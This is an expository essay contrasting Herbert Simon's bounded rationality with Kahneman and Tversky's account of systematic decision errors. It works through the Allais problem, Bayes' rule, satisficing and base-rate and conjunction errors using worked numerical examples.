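# Bounded rationality or bounded irrationality: two ways of describing human decision errors

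## What are decision errors measured against?

Psychologists and economists who study decision-making compare people's beliefs and choices with what a formal rule, or norm, requires. The norm may come from probability theory or from the theory of rational choice. When people depart from a norm, they tend to do so in the same direction as one another. Researchers have described this regularity either as sensible behaviour in a mind with limited time, information and computing power, or as systematic error.

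One pair of choices can be described as either bounded rationality or bounded irrationality. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people to imagine choosing between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 pounds, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. These were large sums, as the median Israeli family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month. Most people, 82 per cent, took the certain 2,400. The same people also chose between a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 and a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, with nothing otherwise, and 83 per cent took the chance of 2,500. Each choice has an obvious reason. An extra 100 pounds isn't worth even a small risk of getting nothing, and 33 chances in 100 feel much like 34, so one may as well try for the larger prize. Together, though, the two choices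 violate the standard theory of rational choice.

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for behaviour that makes sense given limited information, time and computing power. In this view, someone who takes a sure gain, and who goes for the bigger prize when the odds look alike, is using rules of thumb that take little effort and often work well enough.

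"Bounded irrationality" is an informal label for the view that people depart from rational norms in systematic, predictable ways. On this view, the two choices contradict each other, and a psychologist who knows the pattern can predict that most of the next 72 people will contradict themselves too. The view comes mainly from the research of Kahneman and Tversky, although Kahneman himself wrote of "bounded rationality".

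### Expected utility and the Allais problem

The two choices violate expected utility theory, on which a rational person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. A utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. The theory replaced the cruder rule, held by early writers on gambling, that the best gamble is the one with the highest average winnings. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the American statistician Leonard Savage recounts the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century argument against that rule. A pauper holds a lottery ticket that will pay either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the pauper would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000. He proposed that people weigh what the money is worth to them, which grows more slowly than the money itself.

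In modern notation, a prospect P is a list of outcomes x₁, x₂, … xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, and its expected utility is

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x. Bernoulli simply postulated this sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, derived it in the 1940s from conditions on a person's preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out a version with three. Ordering requires that the person can compare any two prospects, if only to be indifferent between them, and that the preferences never run in a circle. Continuity requires that if P is better than Q and Q better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q; no outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities cease to matter. Independence requires that someone who prefers P to Q also prefers a gamble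 that gives P or some third prospect R to a gamble that gives Q or R at the same odds.

Anyone whose preferences meet all three conditions chooses as if maximizing V for some utility function u. The conditions don't fix the shape of u, so both cautious and bold people can satisfy them. Disliking risk is therefore not an error under this theory.

What follows relies mostly on independence. Savage based his own theory on a closely related principle, the sure-thing principle, which he introduced with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily.

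Maurice Allais, a French economist, published a counterexample in 1953, and Kahneman and Tversky's problem is a version of it with smaller sums. Whoever prefers the certain 2,400 to the gamble must have a utility function with

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0).

Whoever prefers the 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to the 34 per cent chance of 2,400 must have

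0.33u(2,500) + 0.67u(0) > 0.34u(2,400) + 0.66u(0),

and subtracting 0.66u(0) leaves

0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.34u(2,400).

The second result reverses the inequality in the first, so no utility function satisfies both, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Kahneman and Tversky also found that 61 per cent of their respondents had made both of these choices, so the contradiction occurs within individuals, not just in the group totals.

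Savage had a way of making the conflict visible without algebra. Imagine that each option is a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. With Kahneman and Tversky's figures, the prizes are these:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: 2,400 for certain | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| First choice: the gamble | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Second choice: 34% chance of 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
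| Second choice: 33% chance of 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

In both choices, the two options give the same result if the draw falls on tickets 35 to 100. On the remaining 34 tickets, the two choices are identical. Someone who follows the sure-thing principle must therefore choose the same way both times.

Savage presented Allais's problem with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000 and admitted that he had first given the common pair of answers himself. After laying the options out as lottery tickets, he changed his second answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man buying a car who adds a $93.85 radio because the extra cost seems trifling, then realizes he would not pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. But Savage also wrote that anyone who still holds both preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle, much as Bernoulli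 had stopped judging gambles by their average winnings. On this view, the principle's authority depends on whether people accept it once they have seen the conflict, and Savage could report only his own judgment.

### Norms for belief

Expected utility needs probabilities, and probabilities have norms of their own. Bayes' rule governs how a person should revise a belief in a hypothesis H on learning some evidence E:

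P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The economist Ken Binmore derives Bayes' rule in one step in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). The probability that H and E are both true equals both P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H). Setting these products equal and dividing by P(E) gives the rule, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Savage illustrates the rule with a shopper who thinks that a grocer's grapes are poor with probability 1/4, fair with probability 1/2 and excellent with probability 1/4. She tastes a few and rates them on a five-level scale. Excellent grapes get the top rating with probability 15/32, fair ones with probability 5/64 and poor ones with probability 1/32, so the overall probability of a top rating is 21/128. If she gives the top rating, the probability that the grapes are excellent rises from 1/4 to (15/32 × 1/4) ÷ (21/128),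 or about 71 per cent. On the utilities Savage assigns, she should now buy three pounds instead of one. If she had treated the three qualities as equally likely before tasting, she would have arrived at 81 per cent. Psychologists call the initial 1/4 the base rate, and neglecting base rates is one of the errors that Kahneman and Tversky attributed to people.

Under the conjunction rule, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), because A holds in every case where A and B both hold. Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people follow this rule by describing a woman named Linda who sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

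### What a norm is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses arithmetic to distinguish three aims a theory of decision can have. A descriptive theory explains or predicts what people do, as a psychology of mental addition would. A normative theory sets the standard of correctness, as the axioms of arithmetic do. A prescriptive theory recommends how particular people should proceed, given the standard and their abilities. A school curriculum, for example, teaches addition in a way children can follow instead of through the axioms.

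Savage distinguished between expected utility as a prediction of behaviour and as a norm. As predictions, he thought his postulates "crude and shallow", useful within limits and often false. He wanted them as a norm, "to police my own decisions for consistency". The normative reading was his own step, and he noted that von Neumann and Morgenstern had not explicitly supported it and might not want it attributed to them. Kahneman and Tversky presented their 1979 findings as evidence against expected utility as a description, and offered prospect theory as a better one. They did not challenge expected utility as a norm. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been their leading critic for more than thirty years. His central complaint, in *The rationality wars* (2024), is that whenever judgment and norm diverged, they located the flaw in the mind and never in the norm. He calls himself a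 contestant, so his history is partisan. But the Allais problem does involve a real choice of this kind, because the same answers can count against the theory or against the people who gave them. Allais had offered his example as an objection to the norm.

Judgment can be tested for coherence, which is consistency with logical rules, or for correspondence, which is accuracy or success in the world. All the norms described so far are coherence norms. In *Rethinking Rationality* (2022), Emmanuel Pothos and Timothy Pleskac draw a similar distinction between theories of rationality that stress consistency with a mathematical framework and those that stress reaching goals.

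The classic argument for coherence concerns betting. According to a theorem that *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a person's bets are coherent if and only if the probabilities behind them obey the axioms of probability. An incoherent bettor who will take either side of any bet is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which he loses whatever happens. This is a good reason to avoid incoherence when a bookmaker can exploit it, but Binmore wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever been obliged to take either side of every bet.

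Coherence does not guarantee accuracy either. Binmore describes a gambler, Alice, who feels lucky at roulette and bets consistently on probabilities that differ from the wheel's real ones. She satisfies all of Savage's axioms, yet she can expect to lose more than a player who knows the wheel. Conversely, physicists know that quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but they keep both because each predicts so well in its own domain. Pothos and Pleskac conclude that consistency alone may not be enough for rationality, and that anyone defending a norm must explain why that framework suits the problem.

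### Where the norms stop

Savage limited his own theory to simplified problems, which he called small worlds. In his standard example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. These three acts and the two possible states of the egg, good or rotten, give six consequences, from a six-egg omelette to five good eggs destroyed, so the whole problem fits in a small table.

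Real decisions do not come with tables of this kind. Savage's principle for using one, "Look before you leap", was to consider every act, state and consequence in advance and settle on a single plan. He wrote that applying this principle to a whole life is "utterly ridiculous", because the task is far beyond human powers. It is too much even for a picnic or a game of chess. He concluded that people must apply the theory to small worlds separated from the large one, and he admitted that he could state no rules for choosing them.

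Gigerenzer and Binmore both read this passage as setting a strict limit on where the theory applies. Binmore compares economists who apply it everywhere to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for the surface of the globe. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in a field, but to more than that when the triangle is the size of a continent. Savage's text is less strict. He ridiculed planning an entire life, but thought that in practice people largely agree on how to isolate a manageable problem. He did worry about simplifying too far. A man choosing between a sedan and a convertible treats owning the convertible as a settled outcome, though its value to him depends on holidays, illness and inflation, which he has left out. Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the fuller problem. He thought this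 was unlikely, but could find no practical test for it.

Gigerenzer turns the idea into a classification. In a small world, the decision-maker can foresee every state and every consequence. Under risk, the person also knows all the probabilities, as in a lottery or at roulette. Under ambiguity, the person knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, as with a slot machine whose odds are secret. Under uncertainty, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, as when a firm launches a new product. Many economists and psychologists also use "uncertainty" for the slot machine, which blurs the case that matters most here. Without a full list of outcomes, nobody can assign a complete set of probabilities, so expected utility cannot be calculated.

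Calculation can also fail when nothing is unknown. The rules of chess determine the value of every position, yet Simon pointed out that working through the game by exact methods would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Gigerenzer's example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n towns. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, which is 12 for five towns, 181,440 for ten, and more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe for 61. The count overstates the difficulty a little, since specialised programs find provably shortest routes through thousands of towns by ruling out whole groups of routes at once. But no known method is quick for every map, and a delivery driver can't run such a program mentally. Savage recognised that his theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute the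 digit, even when this takes more effort than the prize is worth. He wrote that some departures from the theory are "inevitable, and some even laudable", and doubted that anyone could build the effort of thinking into it without paradox.

Uncertainty can't justify the common pair of answers to the Allais problem, because Kahneman and Tversky's respondents were given every outcome and probability, and the arithmetic is short. Anyone who defends those answers has to reject the independence axiom or argue that a quick rule that fails here is worth having for the effort it saves elsewhere. When a firm launches a new product, by contrast, nobody can say which choice maximizes expected utility, or how far short of the maximum the firm fell.

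Even when a problem has a definite answer, researchers can disagree about which norm determines it. In 1968 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people a puzzle about testing a rule, and found that they looked for confirming cases when logic called for possible counterexamples. Pothos and Pleskac recount that in 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater treated the same puzzle as a problem of reducing uncertainty, and by that standard most of the puzzling behaviour made sense. A researcher who reports an error therefore claims both that a person departed from a norm and that the norm applied to the problem the person faced. An experiment can settle the first claim, but the second needs a separate argument.

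## What did Herbert Simon mean by bounded rationality?

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon traced bounded rationality to a field study he made in 1934 and 1935 of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, and neither was trying to take over the other's work. Yet they argued constantly over how much money should go to maintaining the grounds and how much to supervising the children's play. Economics textbooks recommended shifting money from one use to the other until the last dollar did the same good in both. The managers could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either use. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, the recreation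 administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult help, and each judged the budget accordingly.

When people cannot trace how their actions affect an overall goal, they judge those actions by a nearer goal whose progress they can see, and their experience influences which one they pick. Simon thought this happened everywhere. He and a colleague later looked at how a group of executives had read the same business case. The sales and accounting executives thought the company had a sales problem, while the manufacturing executives thought it had a problem of internal organisation.

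Bounded rationality was the central theme of Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). To choose as the classical theory requires, a person must know every option, work out what follows from each, and compare all the results on one scale of utility. Simon asked how people choose when they must search for options, can foresee results only roughly, and have no such scale. He did not fully answer this question in the book, and later admitted that he had described bounded rationality there mostly as a residual category, meaning whatever falls short of omniscience.

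Two papers, from 1955 and 1956, described how such a person might choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the term itself appeared in *Models of Man* (1957). In that book, Simon stated the principle that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the size of the problems it would have to solve to be objectively rational, or even nearly so. The bound therefore depends on both the mind and the problem; for example, the same adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly but find chess far too complex to play that way.

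### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed a procedure for making choices. A person begins with an aspiration level, the lowest result that would count as satisfactory. He looks at options one at a time, compares each with that level rather than with the other options, and takes the first one that reaches it. The level rises if satisfactory options turn up easily and falls if the search keeps failing. If it didn't fall, a person who had aimed too high might search forever. Simon called this satisficing, and he took the idea of an aspiration level from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin.

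Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. This counts $16,000 and $25,000 the same, though any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon's main reply to this objection was that the seller may never have to choose between the two offers, because offers often arrive one after another and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

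He could still ask what the best acceptance price would be. Simon worked this out in an appendix: on any day, the seller should hold out for the amount he can expect to get if he does not sell that day and sets his prices in the best way from then on. Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose that one offer comes each week, that it is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and that the seller must take whatever comes in the fourth week. In that week he can expect the average, $15,000. In the third week he should therefore refuse anything below $15,000, which raises his expected price at the start of that week to $16,000. Working back to the beginning gives these figures:

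| Week | Lowest offer worth taking | Expected sale price if the house is still unsold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,500 | $16,875 |
| 2 | $16,000 | $16,500 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $16,000 |
| 4 | any offer | $15,000 |

A seller who takes the first offer of $15,000 or more, and any offer in the last week, can expect $16,750. That is $125, or less than one per cent, below what the optimal seller can expect. He has an even chance of selling in the first week, while the optimal seller has one chance in four.

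Satisficing looks good here partly because $15,000 falls in the middle of the range. A seller whose aspiration level was $12,000 would take the first offer and average $15,000, which is $1,875 below the best. How well satisficing works depends heavily on where the aspiration level starts and how it changes. Simon said little about either, and he called his own principle for adjusting the level "vague".

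His stronger point was that a man selling his only house can't fill in the table, because he has nothing like the odds of every offer in every future week. Simon thought the seller would settle for "a more bumbling kind of rationality". Without estimating any probabilities, the seller picks a price at which he is sure he could sell by some date, starts well above it, and adjusts as offers come in. He might open at $18,000, receive offers of $13,500 and $14,200, come down to $16,000, refuse $15,100, come down again to $15,000 and accept $15,300.

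Satisficing also avoids the need for a single scale of utility. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, but not know how much prestige would make up for a worse climate. The ordering condition of expected utility theory requires them to have an answer. A satisficer needs only a minimum for each quality and can accept the first job that meets every minimum.

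Simon analysed two positions from the middle of a chess game and estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, would allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for a clearly winning line and then checking the opponent's replies to it, he needed to examine fewer than a hundred. A player who searches this way looks for a good move without checking whether it is the best one.

### The ant and the scissors

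After his 1955 paper on the person choosing, Simon turned to the surroundings in its sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He imagined a creature that needs only food and lives on mostly bare ground with small heaps of food scattered about. It can see a short distance and store enough energy to go some time between meals. It can live by one rule: wander until it sees a heap, then go and eat it.

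Whether this is good enough depends on the environment and the creature's reserves. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of bringing food into view, a creature that can take 50 steps between meals will fail to find any about once in 200 searches (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If it can take 100 steps, it will fail about once in 38,000. Doubling its reserves makes it nearly safe without improving its reasoning. Simon extended the argument to creatures with several needs, such as food and water. They can attend to each need in turn, so they don't have to work out how much food is worth how much water.

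The argument requires only that the creature survive, even if it does not eat especially well. Simon thought evolution set no higher standard. *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012) quotes a passage from his autobiography in which he wrote that natural selection predicts only that survivors will be fitter than their losing competitors, which amounts to satisficing. The creature's survival depends on the heaps being scattered fairly evenly. If all the food lay in one distant valley, wandering would be a bad rule.

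Simon later illustrated the idea with an ant crossing a beach in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), first published in 1969. The ant turns aside for a pebble, climbs a small dune at an angle and doubles back. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but most of the complexity comes from the beach. Simon proposed that people are also quite simple as behaving systems, and that their behaviour looks complex largely because their environment is complex.

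He qualified this claim heavily by counting a person's stored memories as part of the environment. Everything a chess master has learned about chess is then part of the beach, and the ant is only the machinery that searches and recalls. This makes the claim less startling than it first appears, but experiments can still test it.

In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the computing capacity of the person doing it. In an experiment on human error, the experimenter designs the task, so a poor answer may reflect a weakness in the person's thinking or come from a rule that works well on the tasks the person usually meets.

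### Good outcomes and good procedures

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". He called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions. For example, the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals depends on prices and nutritional requirements, not on how the shopper thinks. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so it depends on how the person reached the decision. Simon thought economists usually meant the first and psychologists the second, which helped to explain why they paid each other so little attention.

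A puzzle from *The Sciences of the Artificial* shows the difference. In the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. The other nine letters can be assigned in 362,880 ways. At a minute each, trying them all would take about three years of forty-hour weeks. But someone who starts at the right-hand column sees that 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0, with 1 to carry. The next column is L + L + 1, so R must be odd. In the leftmost column, 5 plus G makes R, so R is greater than 5 and must be 7 or 9. Simon counted 68 branches in a simple search of this kind and thought ten minutes with pencil and paper would be enough. Both methods reach the same correct answer, so they don't differ in substantive rationality.

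Simon thought that, for a travelling salesman with many towns to visit, a theory of rationality had to be a theory of efficient ways to find good routes, because there was no point in prescribing a best route that nobody could compute. This changes what norms can demand of people but doesn't abolish them, because somebody still has to say which deliberation is "appropriate". Simon had conceded in 1955 that deciding which of two procedures is more rational usually requires constructing a broader standard that covers both.

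### The economists' reading

Many economists thought they could keep the old standard of maximizing by including the cost of gathering information. In 1961 George Stigler, of the University of Chicago, analysed a person shopping for a used car. If dealers' prices for the same model are spread evenly between $1,000 and $2,000, a buyer who visits one dealer can expect to pay $1,500. The lowest price found averages $1,333 after two visits, $1,250 after three, $1,200 after four and $1,167 after five. If each visit costs $40 in time and petrol, the fourth is worth making because it saves $50 on average, but the fifth is not because it saves only $33. A buyer who stops at four may not have found the cheapest car but is still maximizing. This is optimization under constraints, in which limited search is the best choice because information is costly.

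Simon said that Stigler had poured the theory of search back into the "old bottle" of utility maximization. Simon had shown the same formal equivalence with the house, and he allowed that in the long run a person with a well-adjusted aspiration level might behave just as an optimizer would. In the table above, the optimal seller's acceptance price falls from week to week, as a disappointed satisficer's does, and an observer who sees only the prices could hardly tell the two apart. But Simon disputed that people could arrive at the optimal behavior by calculation, since Stigler's buyer has to know the spread of prices before deciding how many to look at.

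A person who must weigh the cost of searching against its benefit has a second problem to solve, and Simon complained that theories requiring this multiply the computations they were meant to limit. A buyer, for example, would have to estimate the value of visiting another dealer, then decide how much effort that estimate deserves, then how much effort to spend on deciding that. This regress objection resembles the paradox that Savage suspected in any attempt to include the cost of thinking.

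Economists have a reasonable answer, which goes back to a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman, another Chicago economist. Friedman argued that the test of a theory is how well it predicts, and that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the geometry, though he may know none. On this view, the economist solves the problem of how long to search in order to predict what people will do. People arrive at roughly the same behaviour by habit, by imitation or because competition drives out those who do worse. They don't have to solve the problem themselves, so the regress never begins. A builder who sells two hundred houses a year, for example, will learn what prices to hold out for without writing down a table.

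The answer is most convincing where people repeat a decision often and learn quickly how it turned out, and less so for someone selling their only house. Simon also objected that the successes economists pointed to didn't favour maximization over other decision rules. Demand usually falls when a price rises, but Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, had shown in 1962 that this would happen under many decision rules, because a higher price reduces what people can afford. Becker called any departure from utility maximization irrational, and Simon remarked that his own bounded rationality was therefore "irrationality" in Becker's vocabulary. So the argument over the label was under way before Kahneman and Tversky had published anything on the subject.

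Simon also denied that competition leads reliably to the best behaviour. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* he compared evolution to a walker who always goes uphill and who, starting in San Francisco, will end up on top of Nob Hill, far from Mount Whitney, the highest point in California. Similarly, a country starting from scratch would choose metric units, but one that already uses feet and pounds may never find the change worth its immediate cost.

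A recent theorem supports Simon's premise that the best choice can be out of reach. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studied a person who knows how a piece of evidence came about but has no table of how likely it is in each possible case. An investor reading a company's accounts is in this position, whereas Savage's grape shopper had the whole table. Under a standard assumption in the theory of computation, Liu proved that, unless one action is best whatever the truth, no method can find the choice Bayes' rule recommends in every such problem within a practical amount of time. The result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show that ordinary decisions are intractable. Liu also found that when the evidence can take only a limited number of forms, repeated sampling quickly gets close to the best choice with high probability. But in the hard cases, habit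 and competition can't reach the best choice either, because they are procedures subject to the same limit.

### Which way will people err?

Simon thought that most people cope sensibly with problems too large for them, and his admirers sometimes present him as a defender of human reason against its critics. But he also described people's limits as deficiencies. In 1957, in the introduction to the second edition of *Administrative Behavior*, he described people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), who favour a more positive view of bounded rationality, acknowledge that Simon sometimes endorsed the reading of it as error. In his Nobel lecture, Simon welcomed Kahneman and Tversky's early experiments as some of the most convincing evidence against expected utility as a description of behaviour.

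Simon could not use his theory to predict what experiments would find. In one type of experiment that he described in 1976, people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent X and 30 per cent O. Always guessing X would be right 70 per cent of the time. Most people instead guess X about 70 per cent of the time, and are right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A shortage of computing power can't explain this by itself, because always guessing X is less work. Simon's explanation was that people act as if the sequence had a pattern and try to continue it.

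The evidence on how people revise their beliefs was even more awkward, because it showed errors in opposite directions. Kahneman and Tversky had found that people judging probabilities relied on new evidence, however unreliable, and ignored what they knew beforehand. But the psychologist Ward Edwards had reviewed many experiments in which people changed their earlier estimates much less than Bayes' rule required. After giving her sample the top rating, Savage's grape shopper will be too sure that the grapes are excellent if she ignores how common excellent grapes are, and not sure enough if she is as cautious as Edwards's subjects. Both mistakes could come from a mind with the same limits, so a psychologist has to know which shortcut she is using to predict which one she will make.

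## What did Kahneman and Tversky find?

In 1967 the psychologists Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on people's statistical intuitions and concluded that probability theory was a sound basis for describing how people draw inferences. Lejarraga and Hertwig recount that the field changed direction within seven years. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people rely instead on a few heuristics, which usually serve them well but sometimes lead to severe errors in predictable directions.

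Kahneman and Tversky compared these heuristics to the way people judge distance by sight. A distant object looks less sharp than a near one, so sharpness is a fair guide to distance. But people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on very clear days. Anyone who knows that people use this rule can predict the direction of their errors. Simon's theory made no such predictions because it didn't specify the rule.

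### Judging by resemblance

One of their examples asks whether Steve, a shy, helpful and tidy man with "a passion for detail", is more likely to be a farmer, a salesman, an airline pilot, a librarian or a physician. In problems like this, people rank the occupations in the same order by probability as by how well the person fits the stereotype. Tversky and Kahneman called this the representativeness heuristic. Resemblance is often a good guide, but it leaves out other things that affect probability, such as how common each occupation is. Farmers greatly outnumber librarians, which raises the chance that Steve is a farmer without making him seem any more like one.

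Judging by resemblance also leads people to ignore sample size. Tversky and Kahneman described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which had more days in a year when over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 53 said the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples. If boys and girls are equally likely, the smaller hospital will have about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25.

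In another problem, an urn holds balls of two colours, two-thirds of them one colour and one-third the other. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white. Another draws twenty and gets twelve red and eight white. Most people think the first person has much stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80 per cent is more striking than 60. By Bayes' rule, each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them. Starting from even odds, the first sample gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, and the second gives 2⁴, or 16 to 1. People's estimates were also much less extreme than these odds, the same caution that Ward Edwards had reported. People can therefore be too cautious overall and still be swayed by the wrong feature of the evidence, in this case the proportion of red balls.

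People expect even short runs of chance events to look random. They think the sequence of coin tosses H-T-H-T-T-H is more likely than H-H-H-T-T-T, though each has a probability of 1 in 64. The same expectation makes gamblers at roulette think that black is due after a long run of red.

Some experienced flight instructors made a related mistake. They had noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a smooth landing and better after harsh criticism of a rough one, and concluded that praise does harm and criticism helps. But an exceptionally good or bad landing is partly luck, so the next one will probably be closer to the trainee's average whatever the instructor says.

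### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports the best-known test of whether people ignore base rates. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

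In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the base-rate odds by a number for how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both groups read the same descriptions, so this number cancels out when we divide one group's odds by the other's. The second group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the first group's. If the first group gave a person a 50 per cent chance of being an engineer, the second should have said 84 per cent. The average estimates were 50 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second.

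The participants used the base rate correctly when they knew nothing about a person, answering 30 or 70 per cent depending on their group. But they ignored it when given even an uninformative description. After reading that Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked, both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50 per cent.

In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) acknowledged that Ginosar and Trope had found the opposite of base-rate neglect under apparently similar conditions. When people were given a useless description, they relied on the base rate alone. Most studies' results fell between this and complete disregard of the base rate. Tversky and Kahneman used "neglect" to cover gross underweighting as well as complete disregard, and the weaker sense fits the evidence better.

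The same report contains the taxi problem, which has a single correct answer under reasonable assumptions. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court has found that in the same conditions the witness identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

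The witness could say "Blue" in two ways. The cab could be Blue and the witness right, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. Or the cab could be Green and the witness wrong, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. Bayes' rule therefore gives

P(Blue | witness says Blue) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) = 0.41.

The cab is still more likely to be Green, but people typically put the chance that it was Blue at 80 per cent, which is the witness's reliability. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone gave 15 per cent.

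The 41 per cent figure assumes that a cab of either colour is equally likely to have been in an accident. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which the two companies were the same size but Green cabs had 85 per cent of the accidents. The correct answer is still 41 per cent, but the typical answer fell to 60 per cent. They proposed that people use a base rate when it suggests a cause, in this case reckless drivers at the Green company, and ignore it when it is only a count.

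People neglect base rates even where there is no stereotype to match. Casscells and colleagues told 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result to 5 per cent of healthy people, then asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. The answer is about 2 per cent, because among 1,000 people there will be about 50 false positives and one real case. Almost half said 95 per cent, and only 11 gave the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman themselves pointed out that resemblance can't be the whole explanation of base-rate neglect.

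### Linda

The conjunction rule is simpler than Bayes' rule, and breaking it is harder to excuse. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) gives the Linda problem in full. Linda is "31 years old, single, outspoken and very bright". She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including one that she was a bank teller and one that she was both a bank teller and an active feminist, with one other statement between them.

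Tversky and Kahneman expected people who saw both statements to notice that one included the other. But 89 per cent of undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. So did 90 per cent of graduate and medical students who had taken statistics courses, and 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science at the Stanford Business School. The researchers then removed the other six statements and asked 142 undergraduates which of the two was more probable. Again, 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller.

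A separate group had ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class. Their average ranking matched the probability ranking almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. The ranking is sensible as a judgment of resemblance, because a feminist bank teller does sound more like Linda than a bank teller does.

Doctors made the same mistake with medical problems. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists problems such as one about a 55-year-old woman who had a blood clot in the lung after a gall-bladder operation, and asked them to rank her possible symptoms by likelihood. Partial paralysis is rare in such patients and shortness of breath is common. The list included partial paralysis alone and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, and most doctors ranked the combination as more likely. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91 per cent of answers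 contained this mistake.

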